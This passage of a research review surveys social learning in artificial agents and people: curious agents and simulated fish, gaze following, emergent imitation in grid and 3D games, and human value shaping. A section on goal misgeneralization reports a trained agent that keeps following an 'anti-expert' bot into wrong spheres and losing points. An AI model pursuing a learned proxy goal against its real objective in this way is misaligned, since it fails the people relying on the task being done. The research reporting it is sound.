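The agent's interest also faded as its predictions improved. People are much harder to predict than spheres that follow a short program, so they might hold a curious child's interest longer. But a child with an inborn drive to attend to people could stay interested in a parent even when the parent did nothing new.

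Kim and colleagues also ran a pilot with 12 adults, who watched robotic balls that moved in similar ways. The adults looked most at the balls that moved as if alive, and their overall pattern of attention was similar to the agent's. This is weak evidence about how the preference develops, because adults have spent years learning that living things matter.

### Curious fish that form groups

Rewarding prediction error worked poorly in that room, but it led to social behaviour in simulated fish. In *Parallel development of social behavior in biological and artificial fish*, McGraw, Lee and Wood (2024) put 20 artificial fish in a white-walled virtual tank modelled on one from an experiment with real zebrafish. Each fish had a neural network that received a small image from a camera on the fish's head and chose how to swim and turn. The only reward was for curiosity, and McGraw and colleagues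 tried four versions of it, all based on how badly a network predicted what the fish would see or some feature of it.

With every version, the fish gradually learned to swim closer together, as young zebrafish do. By the end of training, their tendency to turn towards one another was at least as strong as that of adult zebrafish. McGraw and colleagues suggest that this happened because other fish were the least predictable things in view, so a fish would earn more reward by keeping them in sight.

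The researchers then tested whether the fish preferred their own group. They raised four orange fish together and four blue fish together, then gave each fish a choice between an orange shoal and a blue one. Most of the artificial fish spent almost all their time near the familiar colour, while real zebrafish in a similar experiment spent about 62% of their time there.

The individual fish differed a lot, even though they all had the same design and training conditions. *Parallel development of social preferences in fish and machines* (McGraw, Lee and Wood, 2023) reported an average of 85.9% on an earlier version of the test. Five of the eight fish scored above 90%, but the other three scored between 55% and 63%.

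In one further test in the 2024 paper, the preference weakened when McGraw and colleagues cut the curiosity reward to a thousandth of its usual strength. In another, fish that grew up alone showed little or no preference for either colour. Both curiosity and early experience with other fish therefore seem to have contributed to the preference.

Curious fish preferred the familiar colour, which is surprising because the unfamiliar one should have been harder to predict. This is probably because the researchers had stopped all learning before the test. The fish no longer received any reward, but they kept following fish of the colour they knew because doing so had earned them rewards during training. McGraw and colleagues compare this halt in learning to the critical periods of young animals, after which some kinds of learning slow down or stop. They think curiosity produces social behaviour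 only if learning ends in this way.

This means the fish had a habit of following others, without a lasting reward for it. If they had kept learning, they might have become more interested in the new colour. Children keep learning about people for years, so the explanation may not easily apply to them.

McGraw and colleagues gave the fish no social reward, so their results also support Cannell's view. But the white tank made the task easier, since nothing but the fish moved in it. Rewarding prediction error led agents to whatever was hardest to predict, whether or not that was another agent. In Kim and colleagues' room it was random movement, while in the tank it was another fish.

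The researchers partly addressed this by raising fish in a virtual ocean with textured sand, drifting particles and moving patterns of light. The fish still gathered in groups, perhaps because a nearby fish changed more of the image than the particles did. But the ocean contained no larger unpredictable object to compete with the fish. In the simulation by Fernando and colleagues, where a fixed object could also surprise the agents, curiosity produced only a brief preference for the other agent.

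McGraw and colleagues conclude that evolution need not have produced special mechanisms for social behaviour, because general learning mechanisms can be enough. They acknowledge that other mechanisms could also produce social behaviour. Their artificial fish were more social than real fish, and they suggest this may be because the artificial fish did not need to eat, stay warm or avoid danger.

### Learning to follow a parent's gaze

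Triesch, Teuscher and colleagues (2006), in *Gaze following*, instead built in a preference for faces. Their simulation contained an infant, a parent and ten places to look, one of which held an interesting object such as a toy. The object moved from time to time, and the parent looked at its new position after 75% of the moves.

The infant got 1 point for looking at the parent's face, 1 point for looking at the toy and nothing for looking at an empty place. It got no extra reward for looking where the parent looked. It could see which way the parent was facing only while looking at the parent.

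The infant also got bored. Each reward fell to 37% of its previous value with every further step (about a quarter of a second) the infant looked at the same thing, and recovered when the infant looked elsewhere. Without this boredom, the best strategy would have been to stare at the parent's face forever.

The infant first learned to keep looking back at the parent. Later it learned to look from the parent's face to wherever the parent was looking, because this was a good way to find the toy. It still learned this when there were several toys at once, but more slowly.

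If we ignore boredom, following the parent's gaze would be worthwhile even if faces carried no reward. An infant that alternated between checking the parent's face and following the parent's gaze would find the toy on about 75% of its looks away from the parent. Since only half its looks are away from the parent, it would get about 0.375 points per step. An infant that looked around at random would find the toy about 10% of the time and get about 0.1 points per step.

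But the infant would have to look at the parent often enough to discover this, and at first it would have no reason to. A reward for faces gives it one. This fits both Byrnes's idea that a crude inborn preference can direct general learning towards people and Cannell's claim that such a preference only speeds learning up. Triesch and colleagues don't claim that every part of their model is necessary.

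The model is evidence that joint attention doesn't need a separate reward. The infant came to share the parent's attention because the parent's gaze helped it find interesting things. If parents often looked at things that bored the infant, it would have less reason to follow their gaze, whereas an infant with a joint-attention reward would follow it anyway.

Triesch and colleagues also describe an experiment by Corkum and Moore, who showed eight-month-old babies an interesting sight whenever they looked where an adult had turned. The babies learned to follow the adult's gaze. It was harder to teach them to look in the opposite direction, which might mean that babies are born with a tendency to follow gaze. Another explanation, according to Triesch and colleagues, is that the movement of the adult's head may draw a baby's eyes the same way, so babies may look in that direction more often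 before they learn anything about gaze.

Differences between children might help to settle the question. When Triesch and colleagues altered the rewards for looking at faces in their model to reflect findings on autism and Williams syndrome, gaze following developed late or incompletely. Kim and colleagues suggest instead that autism might partly result from differences in curiosity. Affected children should differ mainly in how rewarding they find faces if Triesch and colleagues are right, but should also explore objects differently when no people are present if Kim and colleagues are right.

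## Can agents learn from others without a social reward?

The curious fish and the simulated infant learned to follow others without being rewarded for it. Their designers still gave them intrinsic rewards, the fish for surprise and the infant for looking at faces. Other researchers have trained agents on task reward alone, in worlds that also contain an expert. If such an agent learns from the expert, this is called emergent social learning. It happens only in some worlds, and usually with some help from the designer.

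### Why watching an expert may teach nothing

As Ndousse and colleagues point out, a novice whose return is zero gets no policy update from seeing an expert open a door. The standard update is proportional to:

Σₜ Rₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here Rₜ is the discounted reward the novice collected after step t, and ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the change to the network's connections that would make the novice's action at that step more likely.

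The expert's actions appear in the formula only as part of what the novice saw. A novice that earns a reward still only makes its own past actions more or less probable, so it can't raise the probability of unlocking doors until it has unlocked one.

Another family of methods, called Q-learning, estimates how much future reward each action will bring. After each step, the program moves its estimate Q(s, a) towards this target:

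r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

The estimates start as small random numbers, so at first the network has to connect the open door with what follows, and a novice might learn something from seeing it. But while the novice gets no reward, all the estimates shrink towards zero. The target for the open door is then 0 + γ × 0 = 0, and the network can output zero without learning anything about doors.

Both problems affect any agent when rewards are rare. They are especially awkward for social learning, because an expert is most useful to a novice that can't yet get rewards alone.

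### A game in which mistakes are expensive

In Ndousse and colleagues' game, Goal Cycle, an agent has to visit three identical tiles in the right order. The tiles are placed at random on a 13-by-13 grid, and the agent sees only a 7-by-7 part of it. The agent gets 1 point for the first tile it reaches, whichever that is, and 1 point for each later tile in the correct order. It loses 1.5 points for a wrong tile.

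From any tile, one of the other two is the correct next tile. An agent that chooses between them at random earns 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1.5 = −0.25 points per tile on average. Until it learns something better, its safest plan is to touch one tile, collect the guaranteed point and stop.

A skilled agent can do much better. After the first tile, it tries another. Half the time this is a mistake, but the agent then knows the order and can go round collecting a point at every tile. It loses 0.75 points on average while finding the order, but soon earns them back. To produce experts that could do this, the researchers started with a low penalty and raised it gradually.

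They also gave novices a clue about whom to watch. Each agent's colour shifted from red towards blue as it collected points, and a mistake reset the colour. People and some other animals prefer to learn from successful individuals, and the colour showed which agents were successful.

Each novice trained in the same world as two experts. With no auxiliary loss, every novice in all five runs got stuck at a return of 1, and so did agents that trained alone. The argument about zero returns doesn't quite apply here, because these agents did get some reward. But an agent that always gets 1 point and expects 1 point still has almost nothing to learn from, because the training algorithm, PPO, learns from the difference between the reward an agent gets and the reward it expected.

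Novices with a loss for predicting the next image did much better when experts were present, but agents with the same loss that trained alone still stopped after one tile. The results varied a lot between runs. Some novices matched or outperformed the experts, while others didn't learn the task at all.

The best novices beat the experts by leaving the exploration to them. At the start of an episode, the novice waited while an expert tried the tiles and took any penalties. Once the expert had found the order, the novice followed it. These novices also did better than agents that learned by imitation directly from records of what the experts saw and did.

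Ndousse and colleagues also tried a loss for reconstructing the current image, which doesn't require a network to predict what anyone will do. This helped too, but they are inconsistent about which loss did better. They write in a figure caption that four of five runs with the reconstruction loss beat the experts, but in the main text they write that most runs with the prediction loss did so, and that prediction worked better. The caption is probably mislabelled, since elsewhere in the paper they label agents with the prediction loss as reconstruction agents. Either way, a network that learned to represent what was in front of it could make some use of experts, even without special training in predicting them.

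The quality of the experts mattered. Novices trained alongside less skilled experts still did better than agents that trained alone, but they beat the experts in only one run in five.

### New mazes and missing experts

A novice that has learned to follow experts might be able to use that skill in places it knows nothing about. To test this, Ndousse and colleagues stopped all training and moved the agents to three unfamiliar worlds, each with new experts. One was Goal Cycle with four tiles, which has six possible orders instead of two. The other two were larger grids with a single goal behind walls.

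In the four-tile game, the original three-tile experts repeatedly went to tiles in the wrong order and got large negative scores. Agents that had learned by imitation did even worse than those experts in all three worlds. Novices that had learned to follow did much better, because they could follow the new experts. In the maze, this still worked with two randomly moving agents added, so the novices weren't simply following whatever moved.

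Ndousse and colleagues also trained agents in a version of Goal Cycle with no penalty for mistakes, and these agents did not come to rely on experts. Without the penalty, an agent wandering at random between three tiles earns 0.5 points per tile instead of losing 0.25, so a novice can improve by trial and error from the start. This fits findings that animals rely on one another more when exploring alone takes a lot of effort or is dangerous.

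One novice that the researchers followed closely learned at first to solve the game by itself. After about 500,000 episodes with experts, it depended on them and stopped exploring when they were absent.

The remedy was to make 75% of the remaining episodes solo. The novice then kept its ability to play alone and still used experts when they were present. It scored higher alone than agents that had only ever trained alone, which never got past the first tile. Training with experts had taught it a skill it could use without them, although this result comes from a single agent.

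### When is there anything to gain from an expert?

Borsa, Heess and colleagues (2019) had already shown in *Observational Learning by Reinforcement Learning* that a standard agent could learn from an expert without an auxiliary loss. They first put a learner and an expert in a two-room world, with the goal in one of the eight corners. The expert always had access to the goal's location. The learner was rewarded only for reaching the goal, and in one version of the task it couldn't see where the goal was.

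A learner that searches the corners in a fixed order checks 4.5 of them on average to find the goal. This falls to 2.5 if the expert's movements show which room the goal is in, and to one if the learner can follow the expert all the way. The learner therefore benefits from using the expert, even though it isn't directly rewarded for doing so.

In later tests, agents that had trained in a four-room maze could follow an expert through a nine-room maze they had never seen. When the researchers gradually removed the expert during training, the learner learned to solve the larger maze alone. Ndousse and colleagues point out that these learners did better than solitary ones only when the expert had information the learners could not see. The experts in Goal Cycle were more skilled than the learners but had no such information.

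If the learner can see everything and has unlimited practice, it may have no use for an expert. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022) briefly argues that emergent social learning is impossible in a fully observed tabular world. "Fully observed" means the agent sees everything that affects its reward. "Tabular" means it keeps a separate estimate for every possible situation, as if in a large table, so what it learns in one situation doesn't change its estimates for others.

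To see why, let x stand for everything that affects agent A's reward, and y for the position of an expert that never gets in A's way. The value of an action a is:

Q(x, y, a) = r(x, a) + γ × the average of max Q(x′, y′, a′) over what may happen next

Suppose A starts by estimating zero for every action and keeps recalculating with this formula. The first estimates don't depend on y, and neither do the reward or the way x changes, so the later estimates can't depend on y either. They converge on the true values, so A's best action is the same wherever the expert is, and A would gain nothing by watching the expert.

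The argument fails in two cases. If part of x is hidden from A, A can learn something about that part from the expert's position. And if A uses a neural network instead of a table, seeing an expert in one situation can change how A responds in others like it, because a network treats similar situations alike. Almost every agent discussed so far has used a network, and animals never see everything that matters to them, so the argument rules out very little in practice. But it does explain why experimenters who want to see emergent social learning have to design tasks in which the expert's behavior reveals something the learner can't see.

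### An agent that remembers what it saw

The novices in Goal Cycle could follow an expert, but they didn't learn to continue alone if it left halfway through an episode. A team at Google DeepMind set out to train an agent that could continue, and described the result in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023).

The agent played a three-dimensional version of Goal Cycle, with bumpy ground, obstacles and at least four coloured spheres. It gained 1 point for entering a correct sphere and lost 1 point for entering a wrong one. The agent could go round the correct cycle in either direction, but with five spheres it had only a 1 in 12 chance of guessing a correct order at the start. The expert was a scripted bot that knew the order, but the agent earned no points for following the bot.

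The researchers wanted to separate following from remembering, so they compared the agent's score in three conditions. The expert was present for the whole episode (F), for the first half only (H) or not at all (S). If E is the expert's own score, the transmission score is:

½ × (F − S) / E + ½ × (H − S) / E

The table shows what this gives for some imaginary agents when the expert scores 20.

| Agent | Expert present throughout (F) | Expert present for first half (H) | No expert (S) | Transmission score |
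|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the task alone | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Follows perfectly but forgets | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Follows perfectly and remembers | 20 | 20 | 0 | 1 |
| Follows less well but remembers | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0.75 |

An agent that has learned nothing can also score near 0, and, as the last row shows, an agent that scores 0.75 can still have some memory. The transmission score is therefore easiest to interpret alongside the agent's ordinary score.

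In a small world with four spheres and no obstacles, the two scores changed together in a way that revealed four phases of training:

1. The agent learned to move around, and neither score rose much.
2. It learned to follow the bot, and the transmission score rose to 0.75.
3. It learned to remember the route after the bot had gone, and the transmission score approached 1.
4. It learned to find the order by itself, and the transmission score fell back towards 0 while its ordinary score kept rising.

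By the last phase, the agent was experimenting with the spheres until it found the correct order. It then went round faster than the bot, which always passed through the centre of each sphere even though touching the edge was enough. Agents that trained without an expert never learned to experiment like this. Copying the bot had given the agent enough early success to discover a better method, and it then stopped depending on the bot.

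To check that the agent was using information from the expert, the researchers had the expert demonstrate one of the two correct directions in some episodes and the other direction in others. In 1,000 trials, every correct cycle that the agent completed went in the direction it had seen. An agent that had merely become more active around the expert would have chosen the other direction about half the time.

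The agent could also learn from a person. In the earlier report on this work, *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, the agent reached a transmission score of 0.85 on simple four-sphere tasks with recorded human demonstrations, though these all came from one member of the research team.

### What the agent could not do without

Bhoopchand and colleagues found that the agent needed several things besides the expert. One was a memory, the part of the network that carried information from one step to the next.

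Another was expert dropout, in which the bot repeatedly disappeared and reappeared at random during an episode. An agent that could only follow the bot earned nothing while it was away, but one that remembered the route could carry on. The task reward therefore favoured memory without any extra reward for it.

A third was an auxiliary loss called an attention loss. At every step, the network had to predict where the other player was relative to the agent, and the loss penalized it according to how far off it was. The loss was zero when the agent was alone. Like other auxiliary losses, it didn't reward the agent for following anyone. Calculating it required the other player's true position, but only during training.

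Here, unlike in Lee and colleagues' work, "attention" means only that the network keeps track of where others are. The researchers found a single unit in the trained agent's memory whose activity clearly showed whether the expert was present.

Finally, the difficulty of the worlds had to increase at the right speed. A program widened the range of terrains, obstacles and other conditions when the transmission score was high and narrowed it when the score was low, which kept the score between about 0.75 and 0.85.

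Bhoopchand and colleagues removed these ingredients one at a time and averaged the results over 10 runs. They did the first four tests in simple worlds with five spheres and the last in more complicated ones.

| What they removed | What happened |
|---|---|
| The expert | The agent learned to avoid the spheres and scored zero |
| Memory | It scored zero |
| The attention loss | It treated the expert as background noise and scored zero |
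| Expert dropout | It learned to follow, but could not continue when the expert left |
| The gradual increase in difficulty | It hardly learned when it trained only on the hardest worlds |

The third row is the most important for the question of social rewards. Task reward alone wasn't enough for the agent to learn from the expert without an extra push to represent where the expert was. This was true even though the expert was in plain view and knew the answer, following it gave a large advantage, and the agent's sensors labelled other players as a separate kind of object.

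Adjusting the difficulty was also a kind of social bias, because a measure of copying decided what the agent trained on, even though the agent was never rewarded for copying. In the small world, where difficulty stayed fixed, the agent stopped needing the expert. In the full version, whenever the agent learned to do as well alone as with the expert, its transmission score would fall and the program would change the worlds in response.

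Bhoopchand and colleagues don't expect these ingredients to be enough for every task. Their method assumes that first rewards are easy to find, episodes are short, every mistake can be undone and the correct order stays the same throughout an episode. They also suggest that a stronger learning algorithm or a simpler world might make the attention loss unnecessary.

Some evidence from a harder setting suggests that auxiliary losses are not always enough. In *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning*, experts averaged about 16 achievements per episode in a large world with many possible activities. New agents did almost equally well whether or not they could see an expert. Their transmission scores were −0.06 and −0.01, one with an auxiliary loss and one without, and neither was clearly different from zero. One possible reason is that the experts were often out of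 sight. In an open world, a new agent has to find an expert and stay close to it before it can learn by watching.

### Following a bad example

An agent that learned to copy only because copying earned task reward can keep copying when it no longer does, though in theory it should stop. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) tested the DeepMind agent with an "anti-expert", a bot that visited the spheres in the worst possible order. The agent followed the bot from one wrong sphere to the next and kept losing points. It did far worse than an agent that moved at random, which would usually score 0 or 1.

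The agent had the information it needed to stop, because its network received its past rewards as an input. It could also navigate well. But during training its partner had always gone to the right spheres, so following the partner had earned the same reward as visiting the spheres in the correct order.

Bhoopchand and colleagues found the same weakness. If the bot demonstrated a wrong route and then disappeared, the agent continued along that route alone. In the earlier report, the agent also followed the bot when it switched from a correct route to a wrong one halfway through an episode. But the agent coped well with random errors, and could still succeed by following a bot whose movements were 50% noise, even though it had never met a noisy bot in training. A noisy bot still heads for the right sphere, so an agent that follows it does reasonably well without judging whether it can be trusted.

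These tests show that an agent with no reward for copying can behave exactly as if it had one while its policy is fixed. They don't show that the agent would follow an anti-expert forever, because the researchers had stopped training and the network's connections could no longer change. If training had continued with the anti-expert, the habit would probably have weakened.

Both groups of researchers suggest training the agent with a wider range of partners, including some that are unreliable or have different goals. An agent that had met both good and bad partners would have a reason to check whether following a partner was working.

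### Learning across generations

All these agents learned from an expert that the designers supplied. In *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024) asked whether agents could learn from one another over several generations, with each generation improving on the last. They added no auxiliary loss and no reward for copying.

They used three tasks. In one, agents had to discover a hidden sequence of digits, gaining a point for each correct guess and losing one for each mistake. Another was similar to Goal Cycle, but with a long sequence of goals that didn't repeat, so there was always more to discover. In the last, agents had to find a short route through several cities whose positions they couldn't fully see.

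In one version of the experiment, the agents' networks did not change between generations, and the agents passed on only what they had found out about a particular puzzle. They first trained beside an "oracle", an agent that could see the answer. Each training episode had several attempts at the same puzzle, and the oracle was visible less often with each attempt. With four attempts, for example, it was visible all the time in the first, two-thirds of the time in the second, one-third in the third and never in the last, so the agents had to be able to act alone by the end.

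The researchers also made the oracle sometimes give wrong information. In the digit task, agents trained with very accurate oracles were later worse at building on previous generations, apparently because they relied on others too much. If the oracle was too unreliable, agents didn't learn to use others at all. In the task with a sequence of goals, the oracles that worked best were more accurate than in the digit task, but still imperfect. In ordinary imitation learning, by contrast, better demonstrations generally produce better learners.

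After training, the agents had no oracle. The first generation explored a new puzzle alone, and each later generation could watch an agent from the one before. Performance rose from generation to generation in all three tasks, and the agents did better than agents with a single, uninterrupted lifetime. In the digit task, they also did better than the noisy oracles that had trained them. In the goal task, scores usually dropped a little in the final attempts, when agents in later generations were mostly alone, so they still relied on demonstrations to some extent.

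In the other version, every generation started with untrained networks and learned by ordinary reinforcement learning in a world that contained the previous generation. In the digit task, agents that had learned from one earlier generation did better than an agent that had trained alone for as long as five generations. In the route task, it took two generations to beat an agent that had trained alone for that long, and later generations improved less.

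Some of this benefit came from starting afresh, because an agent that trains for a long time can become stuck in habits it learned early. When Cook and colleagues reset part of a solitary agent's network during training, it improved without watching anyone. But agents that had both the resets and the earlier generation to watch did better than agents with only one, so watching also helped.

These agents managed without an attention loss, which Bhoopchand and colleagues had thought might be possible in a simple world. In the goal task, the grid was only seven squares wide, and a separate input showed the network which squares contained other agents, so it didn't have to work out from an image that other agents existed. The designers also chose the best agent of each generation for the next generation to watch, while people have to decide for themselves whom to learn from. In the digit task,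 newcomers saw the whole previous generation, and in the version without retraining, the program listed that generation's members in order of performance.

Agents can learn more from others than a fixed sequence of moves. *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference* (2026) describes simulated learners that searched for rewards in a grid world whose layout could change. They used simple social cues from an expert, such as what it did or where it went, without trying to work out its goals. They acquired estimates of how valuable different places were and a model of how one place led to another, which helped them when conditions changed. This broader knowledge emerged from a tendency to use social cues, which the designers had supplied.

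### How does this compare with a built-in reward?

"Emergent" describes where the motivation to copy came from. The designers still made social learning more likely, and the table shows some of what they supplied in each case.

| Experiment | What made others easier to notice | Why watching was worthwhile | What taught agents to act alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borsa and colleagues | An input that marked each kind of object separately | The expert knew where the hidden goal was | The expert gradually disappeared over training |
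| Ndousse and colleagues | A loss for predicting the next image, and colours that showed success | Mistakes cost 1.5 points | Solo episodes |
| Bhoopchand and colleagues | A loss for locating the other player | The bot knew the order of the spheres | The bot came and went during episodes |
| Cook and colleagues, goal task | An input that marked other agents | Earlier agents had found part of a hidden sequence | The other agent faded from view |

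An imitation bonus rewards an agent directly for copying. In these experiments, the designers instead set up conditions in which the agent would notice others and learn that copying was useful. The agents were small (Ndousse and colleagues' networks had fewer than 700,000 adjustable connections), and all the tasks involved finding a place, a route or a sequence. The amount of help an agent needs might be lower if it is more capable or higher if its world is more complicated.

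A built-in reward needs a carefully chosen weight, while emergent social learning needs experts and a world where learning alone is hard enough to make them worth watching. Emergent social learning also takes a lot of training. One of Ndousse and colleagues' training runs took 375 million steps, similar to the longest period over which Jaques and colleagues raised their influence reward. The DeepMind agent trained for about 100 hours before it could follow and remember well enough for the worlds to become harder.

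A built-in social reward can also help agents that could learn from others without one. In Lee and colleagues' test with an expert, agents didn't need the joint-attention reward to learn, but they learned faster with it.

Agents with and without an imitation bonus should differ most clearly when copying stops earning task reward and the agents continue to learn. Suppose that in the sphere game, an agent loses 1 point per sphere by following an anti-expert and earns 1 point per sphere by visiting the spheres in the correct order at the same speed. An agent trained on task reward alone would do better to stop following. With an imitation bonus of more than 2 points per sphere, following would remain the better choice. With a bonus between 1 and 2 points, the agent would do best to find the correct order, but it would still do better following the anti-expert than standing still.

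The emergent agent can still pick up bad habits from other agents even though its reward is correct. It may never explore enough to find out that another behavior would earn more reward, and it can't correct these habits once its training ends.

How well an agent does after the expert leaves depends mostly on how it trained. Ndousse and colleagues' novice stopped trying when it was alone, until they added solo episodes to its training. The DeepMind agent, which trained with expert dropout, kept following the correct cycle for several times as long as the expert had been present, well beyond the length of its training episodes. The version that trained without expert dropout failed almost as soon as the expert left. The same training methods could presumably help an agent with an imitation bonus, since the bonus by itself doesn't train it to act alone.

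An imitation bonus, however, would give the agent a reason to look for someone to copy even if it could already do the task well. Emergent learners also follow new experts, as the novices did in the unfamiliar mazes, but only out of a habit that formed while following was useful. In the small world, Bhoopchand and colleagues' agent stopped depending on the bot once it could find the order alone. If people keep copying others after mastering a task, or when copying slows them down, this would be hard to explain by task reward alone, though it could still be a habit left over from when copying helped.

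## Do people find copying rewarding?

People copy one another's choices, accents and habits, but as with artificial agents, this could be learned behavior rather than a sign that copying is rewarding in itself. A first step is to find out how seeing someone else's choice affects the observer. *The actions of others act as a pseudo-reward to drive imitation* (Najar, Bonnet and colleagues, 2020) tested three possibilities.

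### Three ways to be influenced by a choice

Suppose Ana watches Ben choose the left of two slot machines, but doesn't see whether he wins. His choice might affect her in one of these ways:

- **Decision biasing:** Ana becomes more likely to pick the left machine on her next turn, but thinks no better of it, and the effect then disappears.
- **Model-based imitation:** Ana works out which machine Ben seems to prefer. She stores this separately from her own opinion and consults it when she chooses.
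- **Value shaping:** Ana's own opinion of the left machine goes up, as if she had played it and won.

Value shaping is a small change to a standard formula for learning from reward. If Ana plays a machine herself, her estimate Q of its value moves some of the way towards the result r, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

If she sees Ben choose the machine, the same thing happens with r replaced by 1:

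Q ← Q + α(1 − Q)

The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves, and it can differ between Ana's own results and Ben's choices. With α = 0.2, a value of 0.5 becomes 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6 after one demonstration and 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.68 after another. In the version that fitted people's behaviour best, the value of the machine Ben rejected also moved towards −1, so it would fall from 0.5 to 0.2 after the first demonstration.

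Unlike an imitation bonus, the pseudo-reward in value shaping comes from the other person's choice, before the observer has freely chosen anything.

### The experiments

Participants in the first two experiments chose repeatedly between two abstract symbols, and each choice won or lost them a point. The better symbol won 70% of the time and the worse one 30% in the first experiment, compared with 60% and 40% in the second. On some trials, participants instead saw which symbol another player chose. A question mark hid the result, so they couldn't learn from the other player's wins and losses. They then had to select the same symbol before they could continue.

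Participants came in pairs and believed they were watching each other, but a computer generated the demonstrations. A skilled demonstrator picked the better symbol 80% of the time and an unskilled one 20%. Najar and colleagues didn't use a demonstrator that was right half the time because it would have kept switching between symbols, making it more erratic as well as less skilled.

All 24 participants in the first experiment saw both the skilled and the unskilled demonstrator. In the second, half of the 44 participants saw the skilled one and half saw the unskilled one. Najar and colleagues also analysed data on 302 people from an earlier study, in which the symbols' chances of winning drifted over time and the demonstrations were recordings of real players.

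### How to tell the three apart

In many earlier experiments, a single demonstration always came just before a single choice. All three hypotheses predict that people will tend to copy in this setup. Najar and colleagues varied the order, with up to seven demonstrations in a row and sometimes several free choices in a row, which let them look for two further effects.

Decision biasing and value shaping can be told apart by whether the effects of demonstrations accumulate and persist. If Ana sees two demonstrations before she chooses, only the latest affects her choice in the simplest form of decision biasing. If she makes two choices after a demonstration, decision biasing predicts a weaker effect on the second. Under value shaping, the demonstration changes her estimate of the option's value, which stays changed until new results or demonstrations move it.

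| | Do demonstrations accumulate? | Does their effect persist? |
|---|---|---|
| Decision biasing, simplest form | No | No |
| Decision biasing with a short-term memory | Yes | No |
| Model-based imitation | Yes | Yes |
| Value shaping | Yes | Yes |
| People watching a skilled demonstrator | Yes | Yes |

These patterns count against decision biasing, but they don't separate the other two hypotheses. To do that, Najar and colleagues compared how well each model predicted people's individual choices. They estimated that, when the demonstrator was skilled, value shaping was the best model for about 90% of people in the first experiment and nearly everyone in the second. In the large dataset, the estimate was 53%, compared with 25% expected by chance.

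People still gave more weight to their own results than to the demonstrator's choices. This makes sense, since a choice is less certain evidence than a win, but it could also be a bias towards information they gathered themselves.

### People copied skilled demonstrators more

When the demonstrator was unskilled, a model that ignored the demonstrations fitted best in both experiments. In the second experiment, this was true only under the assumption that demonstrations could never make a symbol less attractive. When Najar and colleagues dropped that assumption, value shaping fitted best again, perhaps because some participants treated the demonstrator's choice as a reason to pick the other symbol.

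Participants never saw the demonstrator's results, so they needed another way to judge skill. Najar and colleagues propose that people track how often the demonstrator agrees with them. In their model, the imitation rate α starts at zero, moves towards 1 whenever the demonstrator picks the symbol the learner currently prefers, and moves back towards 0 otherwise. If each step covers a tenth of the remaining distance, three agreements in a row raise α to 0.1, 0.19 and then 0.27. This model predicted choices better than one with a fixed rate.

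The method works only if the learner is already right more than half the time, because a learner with a mistaken preference would come to trust others who share it.

In the large dataset, the better demonstrator was right about 84% of the time and the worse one about 60%. People adjusted their copying to this smaller difference only if the researchers told them the demonstrator's score on an intelligence test. So people regulate their copying, but they can miss a moderate difference in skill.

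### Is it a reward or just information?

The experiments don't show that people enjoy seeing or making a matching choice, although the word "pseudo-reward" suggests it. The researchers told participants that each symbol had the same value for both players, so another player's choice was evidence about which symbol was better. A person who cared only about points would have had good reason to raise their estimate of the chosen symbol's value. Participants also had to match every demonstration before continuing, so the experiments can't separate the effect of watching from the effect of matching.

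Najar and colleagues also point out that a demonstration might add a bonus to what a person finds rewarding, raise the person's estimate of an option's value, or directly make the person more likely to choose that option. All three explanations predict the same behaviour in a task with only one step, so the researchers recommend testing people on tasks with several steps, where the explanations predict different behaviour.

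The participants were also adults, who had spent decades learning that other people's choices are often worth copying. So the experiments are evidence of a computation that adults use when they choose between symbols, but they don't show whether it is innate.

In *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies*, Schultner, Molleman and Lindström (2025) report six experiments with 1,941 participants, in which people changed how they learned from others according to the rewards this brought them. In the researchers' simulations, agents that learned this way developed familiar strategies, such as copying the majority or successful individuals. This process resembles emergent social learning in artificial agents.

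Some evidence also suggests that people sometimes copy others despite incentives not to. *Social Learning with Intrinsic Preferences* (2024) reports that people mostly conformed in tasks with a correct answer, and that incentives not to conform changed this little. In matters of taste, people varied much more in how they used others' choices. We would expect people to conform despite such incentives if they found conforming rewarding, but a strong habit could have the same effect.

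### Copying people with similar tastes

In *Selective imitation on the basis of reward function similarity*, Taylor-Davies, Droop and Lucas (2023) tested whether people prefer to copy those whose reward functions seem similar to their own, and suggest that they do. For example, someone who loves spicy food is a bad guide for someone who can't stand it, however skilled they are at choosing restaurants. Byrnes, by contrast, thinks people tend to copy those they admire.

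In their experiment, 150 adults moved around a grid and collected coloured gems worth different numbers of points. Each participant first watched two simulated agents collect gems. One agent valued the colours as the participant did and the other didn't. The researchers then tested three kinds of copying:

- When participants knew what the gems were worth but couldn't see where they were, 63 of 72 followed the agent with matching values on each of two levels.
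- When all the gems were new and their values unknown, 50 of 72 and then 55 of 72 still followed that agent.
- Other participants saw two new agents alongside the old ones, and then had to choose which new agent to follow. On the first level, 52 of 78 followed the one that had made the same choices as the agent with matching values. On the second, only 41 did, which is no better than chance.

Taylor-Davies and colleagues suspect that some people explored on the last level because they were curious about the gem they hadn't tried. About a third of participants mentioned choosing at random, and some seem not to have understood the task. The researchers told participants that the agents were equally capable, but some might still have thought that one agent was better at the game.

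Tracking agreement could also produce these results, which seem to support model-based imitation because participants apparently worked out what the agents wanted. Suppose a learner keeps a separate imitation rate for each agent. The first agent picks the gems the learner likes, so the learner's imitation rate for that agent rises. When that agent then picks an unfamiliar green gem, the learner values green gems more. If a new agent also picks green, it agrees with the learner, so its imitation rate rises too, even though the learner has never considered what either agent wants.

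Najar and colleagues think people may use both methods. In their task, people had their own wins and losses to learn from, so they had little need to model the demonstrator. When demonstrations are the only source of information, working out the demonstrator's goals may be more useful.

### Taking other people's results with a grain of salt

In *Humans flexibly integrate social information despite interindividual differences in reward*, Witt, Toyokawa and colleagues (2024) studied people whose rewards were similar but not the same. People in groups of four searched a grid of 121 tiles, each for a different kind of salt, and could see one another's choices and results. The correlation between any two people's grids was about 0.6, so rich areas tended to be in the same places but the best tile usually differed.

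Exact copying was therefore a poor strategy. Witt and colleagues proposed that people instead treat someone else's result like one of their own, but as a noisier measurement:

noise in another person's result = noise in one's own result + social noise

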